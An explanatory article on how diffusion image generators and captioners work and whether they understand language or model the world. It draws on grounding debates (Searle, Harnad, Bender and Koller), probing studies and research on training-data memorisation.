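# Whether image diffusion models and image captioning systems understand language and model the world

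## How image generators and captioning systems work

A text-to-image model takes a written description, the prompt, and produces a matching picture. A captioning system, or captioner, takes a picture and writes a sentence about it. Both are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training tunes these weights on pairs of images and texts, mostly from the web. The best-documented text-to-image models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. They reached the general public in 2022 with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and the freely downloadable Stable Diffusion. By November 2026 people were making 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

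People disagree about how image generators turn a sentence into a picture. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, used the phrase "car in the street" to illustrate two possibilities. The network may have memorised superficial correlations between words and pixel values, or it may have learned something about cars, roads and where cars usually are on roads. In the first case, it uses surface statistics, which are regularities among words and pixels that a system can exploit without representing the objects involved. In the second, it must represent scene structure, meaning which objects are present, their attributes, position and depth, and how they relate to each other. This section starts with the training procedure, which doesn't settle the dispute but determines what the network receives and what counts as success.

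### From noise to image

Stable Diffusion follows a design called latent diffusion, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). An encoder network $\mathcal{E}$ first compresses the image $x$ into a small grid of numbers, the latent $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, and a decoder network $\mathcal{D}$ rebuilds the image from it. In the text-to-image version, the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, so a picture 256 pixels wide becomes a grid 32 cells wide, with a few numbers in each cell.

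This step helps because most of the data in a digital image encodes detail too fine for anyone to notice. The encoder and decoder handle that detail, so the diffusion model can use its capacity for what the picture contains and how it is composed. Rombach and colleagues tried shrinking images by factors from 1 to 32. Training was slow at factors of 1 and 2, compression lost too much information at 32, and factors from 4 to 16 worked well.

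Next, for each training image, the program picks a random step $t$ between 1 and some maximum $T$ and mixes Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ into the latent to produce the noisy latent $z_t$. A larger $t$ means more noise, and at step $T$ almost nothing of the picture remains. Adding the noise follows a fixed procedure and involves no learning.

The learning happens in the denoising network, which receives the noisy latent, the step number and the prompt, and has to predict the noise that went in. Its training loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

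$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}(x),\,y,\,\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1),\,t}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,\,t,\,\tau_\theta(y)\big)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

- $y$ is the prompt, in training usually the text that stood beside the image on a web page.
- $\tau_\theta(y)$ is the list of vectors that the text encoder, a separate network, makes from the prompt.
- $\epsilon_\theta(\dots)$ is the denoising network's prediction of the noise, and $\theta$ stands for the weights.
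- $\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ is the true noise, which the program drew from a normal distribution and therefore knows exactly.
- $\|\cdot\|_2^2$ is the squared error, summed over all the numbers in the grid.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training pairs, noise draws and steps.

Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the picture, because the proportions of the mixture are known at every step and subtracting the suitably scaled $\epsilon$ from $z_t$ recovers the clean latent, up to a known scale factor. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of all the noise values that fit both the noisy latent and the prompt, weighted by their probability.

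The prompt helps more when there is more noise. When there is little, the surrounding cells nearly determine what each cell should contain, and the prompt adds almost nothing. When there is a lot, the noisy latent hardly narrows down the picture, and the prompt is the best evidence available of what the original image showed. If the prompt is "a dog to the left of a bicycle", a network that can turn those words into a rough arrangement of shapes will make smaller errors than one that can't.

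The training loss is the only thing that pushes the network towards representing the structure of a scene. Its formula has no term for objects, depth or relations, and nobody gives the network a description of them. If representing them lowers the error, training will tend to favour it. If a simpler regularity lowers the error just as much, the loss does not favour either one. Much of the disagreement about these models is over whether such regularities exist, and for which prompts.

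To generate a new image, the program starts from a grid of pure noise. The denoising network predicts the noise in it, a sampling rule removes part of that noise, and the slightly cleaner grid goes back into the network for the next step. Rombach and colleagues used 250 steps when they measured their text-to-image model, while Chen and colleagues used only 15 on Stable Diffusion. After the last step, the decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass. A different starting grid gives a different picture for the same prompt, so users who dislike a result can try again.

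### How the prompt reaches the picture

The prompt's vectors enter the denoising network through cross-attention, at several of its layers. Each cell of the forming image produces a query vector, and each word-piece of the prompt produces a key vector and a value vector. (Word-pieces, or tokens, are the short chunks into which these systems cut text.) With the queries stacked in a matrix $Q$, the keys in $K$ and the values in $V$, the layer computes

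$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key. The product $QK^{T}$ scores every cell against every word-piece, and the division by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax function converts each cell's scores into positive weights that add up to one. The cell then receives the average of the value vectors under those weights.

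For the prompt "a red cube and a blue sphere", the cells where the cube is forming should draw on "red" and "cube", but cross-attention equally allows them to draw on "blue". Giving each attribute to the right object, which researchers call attribute binding, must come from the learned weights or from the text encoder, whose vector for "cube" may already encode that this cube is red. The denoising network also contains self-attention layers, which use the same formula to let image cells take information from one another, so that distant parts of a picture can fit together.

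Classifier-free guidance strengthens the prompt's influence. At each step, the network predicts the noise once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the sampler amplifies the difference between the two predictions by a chosen factor. In the model of Rombach and colleagues, guidance lowered the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 23.31 to 12.63.

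Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder together with the denoising network. Many later developers have instead taken an encoder that somebody had already trained for another purpose and frozen it, so that its weights stay as they are while the denoising network learns. Three kinds are common:

- **CLIP**, which OpenAI trained to match captions with images. Stable Diffusion v1 uses its text half. Version 2.0 switched to a replica, OpenCLIP, and the programmer Simon Willison noted at the time that many tricks of phrasing then stopped working.
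- **T5**, a Google model trained on text alone, which Google's own image generator Imagen used in 2022.
- **A large language model**, the kind of network behind chatbots. Qwen-Image, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in August 2025, builds on the company's Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also accepts images.

A diffusion system has at least two networks that could process language, and one of them may have been trained without any images. When Stable Diffusion gets a sentence right or wrong, either network could be responsible.

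### Captioners and contrastive models

A captioner also has two parts. In the one that Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained at Google DeepMind for *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*, an image encoder converts the picture into a sequence of vectors, and a text decoder uses cross-attention to read these vectors as it writes the caption. The queries come from the text and the keys and values come from the image, the reverse of a diffusion model.

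Training uses next-token prediction, as in a language model. For an image $x$ with the caption $w_1, w_2, \dots, w_n$, the loss is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1},\,x)$$

The term $p(w_i \mid \dots)$ is the probability that the decoder assigns to the correct next word-piece, given the picture and the correct words so far. The loss is small when those probabilities are high. To caption a new picture, the decoder produces one word-piece, adds it to the text, and repeats.

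A captioning model can partly reduce this loss without using the image. After "a man riding a", the words alone make "horse" and "bicycle" likely and "cloud" unlikely. Knowledge of which words are likely to follow others is called the text prior. Tschannen and colleagues point out that the image helps a great deal with the first few word-pieces of a caption, while later ones depend more and more on the text already written. They also trained a variant that is partly prevented from relying on the text prior. For 75% of the training examples, its decoder had to predict all the word-pieces at once from the image alone.

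Contrastive models, of which CLIP is the best known, use one encoder to turn each image into a single vector and a second encoder to do the same for each caption. Training takes a large batch of image-caption pairs (8,000 or 16,000 in the comparison models that Tschannen and colleagues built), raises the similarity between each image and its own caption, and lowers it for all the mismatched pairs. The trained model can pick the best caption for an image from a list, but it can't write captions or generate images.

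Many image generators use CLIP's text encoder, so the limits of CLIP's training task matter. CLIP learns to match images to captions within a batch. A batch of captions from the web will seldom contain both "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog", so the model can usually pick the right caption by registering only that a dog and a cat are involved. Learning which animal is chasing the other would reduce the loss very little. A captioning model assigns a probability to the word at each position, so word order affects its loss on every example, although it can predict much of that order from patterns in text, without using the image.

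Image generators and captioners mirror each other, and probability notation makes this exact. A text-to-image model approximates $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of an image given a text, while a captioner approximates $p(y \mid x)$. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$p(x \mid y)\,p(y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x)$$

Given a perfect generator and the frequency of each caption and each image, one could in principle derive the perfect captioner, and vice versa. Researchers do something similar in practice when they use a diffusion model's loss to choose among captions. Both tasks involve the dependence of text on image, but the generator also needs background knowledge of images, $p(x)$, while the captioner needs background knowledge of captions, $p(y)$.

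A sharp, well-lit picture or a fluent caption is weak evidence of understanding, because a network could produce either while ignoring the prompt or image it was given. The evidence has to come from how well the picture and the text match, preferably in cases where guessing from background knowledge would give the wrong answer.

Image generation reverses captioning, with one difference. A caption can leave out whatever is hard to describe, but an image generator has to fill in the whole image, including details the prompt didn't mention.

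Developers now also use captioning systems to train image generators. The Qwen team explained in a technical report, quoted by Willison, that they had a captioner describe Qwen-Image's training pictures, explicitly stating object attributes and spatial relations. Web text often omits these details. Training on such captions rewards a generator much more for using words like "left of", because those words now predict something about the image.

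### The systems of 2026

Current image generators are rated far above the first public ones. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* rates models based on people's choices between pairs of images. In a version with entries up to September 2026, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst had 1,195 points, DALL-E 2 had 542, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 had 455, the lowest score of the 165 models listed.

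Newer image generators differ from older ones in two ways. The first is that some use a large language model as the text encoder, as Qwen-Image does. Qwen-Image also replaces the older type of denoising network with a transformer, the architecture of language models, in which text and image vectors pass through shared attention layers. The second is the unified multimodal model, a single system that both reads and produces text and images. Some unified models, such as DeepSeek's Janus Pro, cut images into tokens and generate them one after another, like words. Others keep diffusion inside the unified network, as in Transfusion, a research design from Meta that uses one transformer trained with next-token prediction on text and a denoising loss on images. Unified models don't always produce good images. Janus Pro scored 532 on the same leaderboard, about level with DALL-E 2.

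Only some developers of leading image generators have disclosed whether their systems use diffusion. Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2, Imagen and Qwen-Image all do. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) describes MAI-Image-2.6 as diffusion-based, with a flow-matching loss. The model ranked second among text-to-image models on the voting site Arena at its release in August, according to Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026). In flow matching, the network learns which way to move each noisy latent along a continuous path from noise to image, instead of predicting the noise. Generation still starts from noise and proceeds by repeated small corrections.

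OpenAI, whose models held the top three places in Arena's (2026) art ranking of 29 November, has been less open. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026), the company called Images 2.0, released in April 2026, a "generalist model" and declined to say whether it used diffusion, token-by-token generation or a mixture. Google has not disclosed the architecture of Nano Banana Pro either, though the product's other name, Gemini 3 Pro Image, ties it to the company's main language model.

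Both of these systems go through a reasoning stage before they produce a picture and can search the web during it, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation*. If such a system handles an intricate prompt correctly, the language model may have worked out the arrangement beforehand, so the success is weak evidence of what a diffusion model can do by itself with a sentence.

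### Looking inside a network

The available evidence comes from pictures and captions, and from a network's activations, which are the numbers its layers pass to one another while it runs.

A linear probe is a simple predictor that researchers train to read a property, such as depth, from a network's activations. It computes little more than a weighted sum, so it can succeed only if the activations already contain the property in a fairly explicit form. Chen and colleagues trained separate probes for each of 16 self-attention layers at each of 15 denoising steps in Stable Diffusion v1, using 246 generated images for training and 371 others for testing. A network has so many activations that a probe can also find a match by accident, so they ran the same test on a copy of the network with random weights as a baseline. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the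 network uses it.

An intervention tests whether a network uses the information that a probe finds in its activations. Researchers change an activation while the network is running, keep everything else the same, and check whether the output changes as predicted. Chen and colleagues used a separate, ready-made detection model to map the main object's position in the finished image. They shifted that map sideways and vertically, and adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the shifted map. Then they continued the denoising with the same prompt and starting noise. If the object appears in the new place, the network was using that information to position it. The result applies only to the property, layers and steps that the researchers altered. A large enough change can also push a network into states that it would never reach by itself, so the size of the effect needs careful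 interpretation.

Both methods require access to the network's activations, which the makers of closed systems don't give to outsiders. Chen and colleagues studied version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion, which is closely related to the model ranked last on the 2026 leaderboard.

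## What would count as understanding language or having a world model

Researchers can probe a network for depth because depth has an exact definition. "Understanding" and "world model" need definitions too, and people who argue about image generators often mean different things by them.

Understanding language can mean at least three things, and a system may manage one without the others:

- Compositional standard: the system responds correctly to new combinations of familiar words. A generator that has learned "dog", "cat" and "chasing" from other sentences should be able to draw a cat chasing a dog.
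- Structural standard: the system's internal states mirror the structure of the sentence. Somewhere in the network, one state stands for the animal that chases and a different one for the animal that runs away.
- Grounding standard: the system's words connect to things. Its internal state for "dog" is about dogs, whether or not a person is there to interpret it.

The compositional standard is the easiest to test. It calls for compositional prompts, whose meaning depends on how the words combine as well as on which words occur. Take a generator that registers only which words are present. For this generator, "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" are the same input, so it draws the dog as the chaser with the same probability $q$ in both cases. It gets the dog-chasing prompt right with probability $q$ and the cat-chasing prompt right with probability at most $1-q$. Its average score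 is therefore at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(q+(1-q)\big)=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

A score reliably above one half on such pairs means that word order affects the picture. But the training data may have contained many captions for both chases, so a convincing test needs combinations that are unlikely to be in that data.

The structural standard is about how the system gets its answers. Programmers used to build the structure in by hand. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, carried out typed instructions such as "Pick up a big red block" in a simulated world of blocks, cones and balls. Parsing rules analysed the sentence, inference rules worked out where a block was after a move, and an axiom ruled out any reading that put two blocks in the same place (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023, *The Vector Grounding Problem*). Within its small world, SHRDLU did well on the compositional and structural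 standards. Nobody writes such rules into a neural network, so researchers have to search its activations for states that do the same job.

It is harder to say whether SHRDLU's word "block" was about anything, because Winograd chose what each word corresponded to. Three thought experiments have shaped the debate about grounding. All three were devised with text-processing systems in mind, so each may apply differently to a system that also handles images.

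### Searle's Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) disputes some researchers' claim that Roger Schank's programs at Yale literally understood the stories they answered questions about. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, people say no, even though that isn't in the story. The programs could answer such questions by using stored information about restaurants.

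Searle imagined doing the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room and can't read Chinese. People outside hand him three batches of Chinese writing, which they call a script, a story and questions. An English rulebook tells him which shapes to hand back in response to which shapes, and in time his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, which he understands, and to the people outside both sets of answers look equally good. Since he still understands no Chinese, Searle concluded that running the right program can't be enough for understanding.

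Defenders of AI replied that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This answer assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, no process running in his head does either, and the defenders can reject that assumption. Searle thought it absurd to credit such a process with understanding, since it has only information about which squiggle follows which.

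The objection most relevant to image systems is the one Searle called the robot reply. According to this reply, a computer's symbols would be connected to the world if the computer were inside a robot with a television camera and movable limbs. Searle answered that the man in the room could do the computer's job here too. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives would come from the camera, and some of those he hands out would move the robot's legs, but he wouldn't know either fact, so the camera would only give him more symbols.

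The same applies to a text-to-image model. The man would receive lists of numbers, multiply and add them according to the rulebook, and hand out more numbers, which someone outside displays as a picture of a dog. If he saw the display, he would recognise the dog, but only because he has his own eyes and memories of dogs, which aren't part of the program.

Searle's argument applies equally to a perfect image generator and a terrible one, because it depends only on both running programs. No experiment on a diffusion model could confirm or refute it. Someone who accepts the argument can still ask whether the model meets the compositional and structural standards, which don't require understanding in Searle's sense.

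### Harnad's dictionary

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made the worry about meaning more specific with the symbol grounding problem. His example is a person who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more Chinese words. As Coelho Mollo and Millière retell it, the learner is stuck on a merry-go-round of symbols and can't get from them to the things they refer to.

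Harnad wanted symbols to have meaning for the system itself, instead of meaning "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", in the words of *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022). Unlike Searle, he thought the problem could be solved. Some symbols would get their meaning from iconic representations, which preserve the shapes that objects project onto the senses, and from categorical representations, which keep only the features that distinguish one category from another. He expected neural networks to be good at providing both.

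Image systems come close to this proposal. A contrastive model such as CLIP learns which visual features go with the word "dog", and a captioner learns to produce the word when those features are present. If a learned link between a word and how a thing looks is enough, both have begun to connect words to things and not only to other words. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that CLIP has a link of this kind, though a very limited one compared with an animal's. They doubt that it solves the problem, because it ties one internal representation to another and leaves unexplained why the visual representation is about dogs.

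### The octopus and the unlabelled photographs

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. By form they mean the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or the bytes that encode a text. They define meaning as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

where $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of communicative intents, the things that speakers want to get across. Each pair $(e,i)$ in $M$ links an expression to an intent that it can evoke. To understand an expression is to recover $i$ from $e$. Since intents concern things outside language, a learner who sees only expressions never sees the other half of any pair.

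In their illustration, two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict one speaker's replies. Then it cuts the cable and replies in that person's place. It handles small talk well. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies with stock praise, which she takes as meaningful. When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

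The story contains a prediction about behaviour as well as a claim about meaning. The prediction has not held up well. Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out in 2023 that language models often give plausible answers to questions like the catapult one, so in their version of the story the islanders may never notice the switch. The claim about meaning still applies in that version, but it is then only about grounding.

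Bender and Koller also imagined training a language model on English text and a very large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. A tester then shows the model a photograph and asks how many of the dogs in it are jumping. Their point was that this test would be unfair, because nothing in the training data connects the word "dog" to any part of a photograph.

Text-to-image models and captioners get this missing connection because they train on images paired with text. Bender and Koller accepted that a system could conceivably learn meaning from such data, to the extent that the data represent what speakers intended. So their argument applies to a frozen, text-only encoder like T5, but it doesn't rule out grounding in a captioner or a denoising network. In the octopus story, the encoder is the octopus, still under water, and the denoising network is a second animal that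 has photographs of the islands and learns which of them go with the octopus's signals.

Pairing words with images has its own limits. Web captions reflect only a small part of what people use language for, and words like "promise" and "yesterday" don't correspond to anything in particular in a photograph. Bender and Koller also cite research on children that suggests pairing isn't enough. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German, and infants in another study learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds when they heard them from a person but not when they heard them on television. Television pairs words with pictures, but it didn't give the children another person who paid attention to the same thing as they did. This is evidence about how children learn, though, and a network trained on a web-sized collection of captions may learn differently.

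### Are pictures only more symbols?

Searle's answer to the robot reply suggests a general objection to grounding language in images. A digital picture is a list of numbers, and so is a sentence once a computer encodes it. Training a network to match the two would then be like trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-French dictionary instead of a Chinese-Chinese one, when you know neither language.

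The comparison leaves out how photographs are made. The word "dog" refers to dogs by convention, whereas a photograph of a dog is formed by light from the dog and preserves much of its shape. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in a footnote that images may give a network more direct access to properties like shape than language does.

Yet they don't think resemblance is enough. Mappings that preserve structure are easy to find between almost any two collections of things, so having one can't by itself make a representation be about anything. They describe an experiment in which GPT-3, a language model trained on text, saw a few colour words with their numerical colour codes and then produced good codes for colour words not in the examples. Its internal arrangement of colour words seems to match the arrangement of colours, but they think even this match isn't enough to make the internal states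 refer to colours.

Coelho Mollo and Millière call the version of Harnad's problem that arises for neural networks the vector grounding problem. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding:

- referential: a representation connects to something in the world;
- sensorimotor: a word's representation connects to representations from perception or movement;
- relational: a word connects to other words;
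- communicative: speakers work out a shared understanding in conversation;
- epistemic: words connect to a store of facts.

They argue that only referential grounding connects a system's symbols to things in the world and not just to other symbols. It requires an internal state that carries information about the thing it represents, as smoke carries information about fire, and a history of learning or selection that gave the state the function of carrying that information. This history makes error possible. Neurons in the visual cortex that evolved to detect edges misrepresent the scene if they fire when there is no edge, whereas smoke without fire is not an error because smoke has no function of indicating fire.

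Their sensorigraph thought experiment is meant to show that richer data can't replace the right history. Implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would have far more sensory data than any captioner, but like a language model, it would only be predicting the next item in a record of other people's interactions with the world.

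They consider CLIP and DALL-E 2 poor candidates for referential grounding because nothing in their training gives them a function that depends on how the world is. They see better prospects for language models fine-tuned on human ratings of truthfulness, since a false answer then counts as a failure. Contact with the world can be indirect. Most people can talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it because they heard of it from others, and a language model could be another link in that chain of communication. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) likewise traces any connection a language model has to the world back to human speakers, whose use of words to refer to things leaves patterns in language that training turns into numerical relations.

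The verdict on DALL-E 2 is in tension with another claim in the same paper. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a network trained only to predict moves in a board game may acquire the function of tracking the game, because learning the rules is the most efficient way to predict the moves. Some internal states of an image generator may likewise acquire the function of representing objects, if this is the most efficient way to predict the noise. Probes and interventions can help settle whether they have. There is still a doubt about what the states would represent, because the training loss compares the network's output with noise in an image and never with the objects shown, such as a dog. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a later blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that a model that takes in pixels still needs the right learning history to represent more than "patterns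 in pixel space".

Captioners are somewhat better placed than generators here. A caption can be true or false of its picture, and training penalises a captioner for giving a low probability to the words that a person chose. A prompt is closer to an instruction, so a picture that ignores it is a failure but not a false statement about the world. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. Coelho Mollo and Millière use it when they discuss a robot that follows spoken commands, and it applies equally well to image generators.

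Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what a model gains from referential grounding if this isn't evidence that it understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model can have grounding without understanding. They note that the neurons that detect edges represent edges without understanding anything about them. So even a model that clearly met the grounding standard would not persuade Searle that it understands language.

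### Two senses of "world model"

"World model" has a static and a predictive sense. In the static sense, a world model is a set of internal variables that stand for features of a scene and that the system uses to produce its output. Let $h$ be the network's activations and $s$ a feature of the scene, such as the position of a cup. Saying that the network has a static world model that includes $s$ means that a probe $g$ can recover the feature, so that $g(h)\approx s$, and that changing $h$ until $g(h)$ equals a different position $s'$ moves the cup to $s'$ in the finished output.

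In the predictive sense, a world model predicts how a situation will change over time or under an action. It approximates

$$p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t, a_t)$$

the probability of the next state given the present state and the action taken, where $t$ now counts moments in the world. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built an agent around such a predictor. One network compressed each frame of a video game, another predicted the next compressed frame from the current one and the player's action, and a small controller chose the actions. In a game about dodging fireballs, they trained the controller entirely inside the predictor's imitation of the game, and it then played the real game successfully.

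The standard example of the static sense also comes from a game, Othello. Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on written records of moves, without information about the board or the rules. Each move flips some of the opponent's discs, so the legal moves depend on the whole game so far. Probes could nevertheless read the contents of each square from the network's activations. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different position, the network's predictions shifted towards the moves legal in that position. Chen and colleagues later took the same approach to Stable Diffusion.

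Tests of behaviour can also expose a poor world model that high next-step accuracy can hide. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a model's outputs are consistent with a single underlying world. The model should accept the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same state, and if the sequences lead to different states, it should accept some continuation after one that it rejects after the other. A transformer trained on directions for New York taxi rides nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by its answers was incoherent, and its performance dropped when the researchers forced detours.

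"The cup is to the left of the plate" and "the plate is to the right of the cup" describe the same arrangement, so an image generator with a consistent model of space should produce the same arrangement for both. The pictures may differ in other ways, because people may use the two phrasings in different circumstances, and a well-trained generator would learn that.

A still-image generator can be tested directly only for the static sense, because it never receives an action or has to predict a later moment. Its denoising steps remove noise from a single image and don't represent time passing in the scene. Drawing "a glass just after it hit the floor" requires some knowledge of what follows a fall. However, the generator may have learned what broken glasses look like from photographs with similar captions, without being able to work out the result from the state before the fall.

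### Three hard cases

A good definition should give sensible answers in odd cases, such as a lookup table that stores one correct picture for every possible prompt. The table would pass any test of the compositional standard, as well as the consistency test for pictures. It would fail the structural standard because its entries share no parts, so changing how "red" looks in one picture would not change the others. It would also lack a world model, because it has no internal variables from which it produces the pictures.

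Such a table can't exist in practice. With 1,000 nouns, 20 adjectives and 10 relations, there are $(20\times1000)^2\times10$, or 4 billion, prompts of the form "a red cube to the left of a blue sphere". Adding a third object with its own adjective and relation brings the total to 800 trillion. Success on many unfamiliar combinations is therefore good evidence against pure memorisation, although behaviour alone could never rule out a big enough table. A network could still succeed through other shortcuts, such as storing fragments of pictures and stitching them together.

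A renderer, the kind of program that draws the frames of an animated film, has a world model by the static definition but understands no language. It reads a file in which somebody has typed the shape, colour and coordinates of every object, and computes what a camera would see. Changing a cube's coordinates in the file moves the cube in the image, so the renderer has scene variables and uses them to produce its output. If the scene was first described in words, the person who wrote the file interpreted them. A text-to-image system's scene variables are therefore evidence that it understands language only if it derives them from the prompt.

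The last case is a painter who has never seen an okapi and works from a description of it as an animal about the size of a horse, with a head like a giraffe's and striped legs. The painting may get many details wrong, but it's still of an okapi, and few people would deny that the painter understood the description. So grounding requires neither contact with the object nor accuracy. As with uranium, other people's words provide the connection to the object. The painter has seen horses and stripes, however, and would accept correction from somebody who has seen an okapi. An image generator has photographs instead of the painter's experience of horses, and it meets the compositional standard if it can combine familiar parts into an animal missing from its training images. It is harder for the generator to match the painter's ability to accept correction, because its weights don't change after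 training.

### What researchers would have to observe

The evidence needed to show grounding depends on the theory. Searle would accept none, because he denies that any program could be enough for understanding. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, researchers need evidence about training as well as the finished network. Comparing copies of the network saved during training could help by showing whether a state that tracks some property became stronger as the network came to rely on it. The other standards require experiments on the finished system.

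| Claim | Observation that would support it | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional standard | Correct output on many unfamiliar combinations, including pairs that differ only in word order | Memorised fragments, or a separate language model that did the planning |
| Structural standard | A change to the internal state for one word's role, such as the colour of the cube, alters that part of the picture and leaves the rest alone | A change so large that it disrupts the network in some other way |
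| Grounding standard | A state that tracks a real property across photographs, drawings and descriptions, can be in error, and persisted in training because it tracked that property | A state that tracks only patterns in pixels or words |
| World model, static sense | A simple probe recovers a feature of the scene, and altering that feature internally changes the output to match | Information that is present but unused, if the researchers ran only the probe |
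| World model, predictive sense | Correct predictions of later states under different actions, consistent across different routes to the same state | Familiar sequences from the training data |

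## The argument that following a prompt requires representing the scene

Showing that a network has a world model in the static sense takes probes and interventions. A popular argument tries to get there from the pictures alone, on the grounds that nothing could draw so many different scenes to order without representing them. It has four premises:

1. Text-to-image models produce fitting images for new prompts.
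2. There are too many possible prompts for stored examples to cover.
3. A fitting image needs positions, occlusion (which object hides which), scale and lighting that agree with one another.
4. The only way for a network of limited size to achieve this, or at least the cheapest way, is to represent scene structure.

If all four are true, text-to-image models represent scene structure.

Premise 1 is a claim about behaviour that tests can check, and it holds better for some prompts than for others. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) show that Stable Diffusion 2.1 can draw lizards and goldfish in unfamiliar colours. But when they asked for a panda in an unusual colour, the model tinted the background or the lighting instead. Such failures don't refute the argument, but they limit its conclusion to the prompts that the model gets right.

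Premise 4 has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, representing the scene is the only way for any network of limited size to follow a prompt, so a single counterexample would refute it. In the weak version, representing the scene is only the most efficient way. This is easier to defend, but the conclusion doesn't follow unless we also assume that training finds the most efficient solution.

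### Counting the prompts

Raising the lookup table's vocabulary from 20 adjectives to 50, with the same 1,000 nouns and 10 relations, brings the number of two-object prompts from 4 billion to

$$(1{,}000\times 50)^2\times 10 = 25{,}000{,}000{,}000$$

Stable Diffusion's training set had 160 million images, according to *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023). If each image showed a different scene from the list, they would cover 0.64% of it.

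The network is also too small to store the images it trained on. Nasr and colleagues report that it has 890 million weights, or between five and six per training image. Even after compression, an image 512 pixels wide takes up 16,384 numbers, in a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each.

The count is inflated in some ways. It includes many scenes twice, once with "left of" and once with "right of", and nobody will ever ask for most of the combinations. People's requests cluster around a much smaller number of subjects.

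A bigger problem is that the count rules out only the storage of whole pictures. The 25 billion prompts contain just 50,000 adjective-noun phrases. A program that stored one cut-out picture for each phrase and one placement rule for each of the 10 relations could produce something for every prompt with 50,010 entries. The training set has 3,200 images per phrase on average, although the distribution is very uneven and some phrases, such as "orange panda", probably have few.

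The cut-out program would make ugly collages, with shadows pointing in different directions and mice as big as horses. It would still have to track where each cut-out goes, so it would represent two positions, which is a small amount of scene structure. It would not represent depth, lighting or solid shapes. Scene structure therefore comes in degrees, and the argument relies mostly on premises 3 and 4 to show that image generators have more of it than the collage program.

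### What diffusion models copy

Diffusion models do store some whole training images. Nasr and colleagues took the 350,000 images with the most near-duplicates in Stable Diffusion's training set and generated 500 pictures from each one's caption, 175 million in all. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, so they flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 pictures were almost identical. They then compared the flagged pictures with the training images, confirming 94 copies with a strict test of pixel distance and finding enough others by eye to bring the total to 109.

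That is about 3 in 10,000 of the images they targeted, which they picked because duplicated images are much more likely to be memorised. Google's Imagen copied more, reproducing 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training images and 3 of the 500 most unusual ones, each of which occurred only once in the data. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most unusual images. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to Imagen's larger network, longer training and smaller dataset.

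These figures are a lower limit. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a method, applied to Stable Diffusion and a smaller model, that finds candidates for memorised images without using captions or the training set, so searches that start from captions may have missed some. The definition of a copy is also narrow. Nasr and colleagues don't count Stable Diffusion's picture of Barack Obama, which is easy to recognise but isn't close to any single training image, and they wouldn't count a picture pieced together from parts of ten photographs. Their study makes wholesale copying a poor explanation of most outputs, but it doesn't test the collage explanation.

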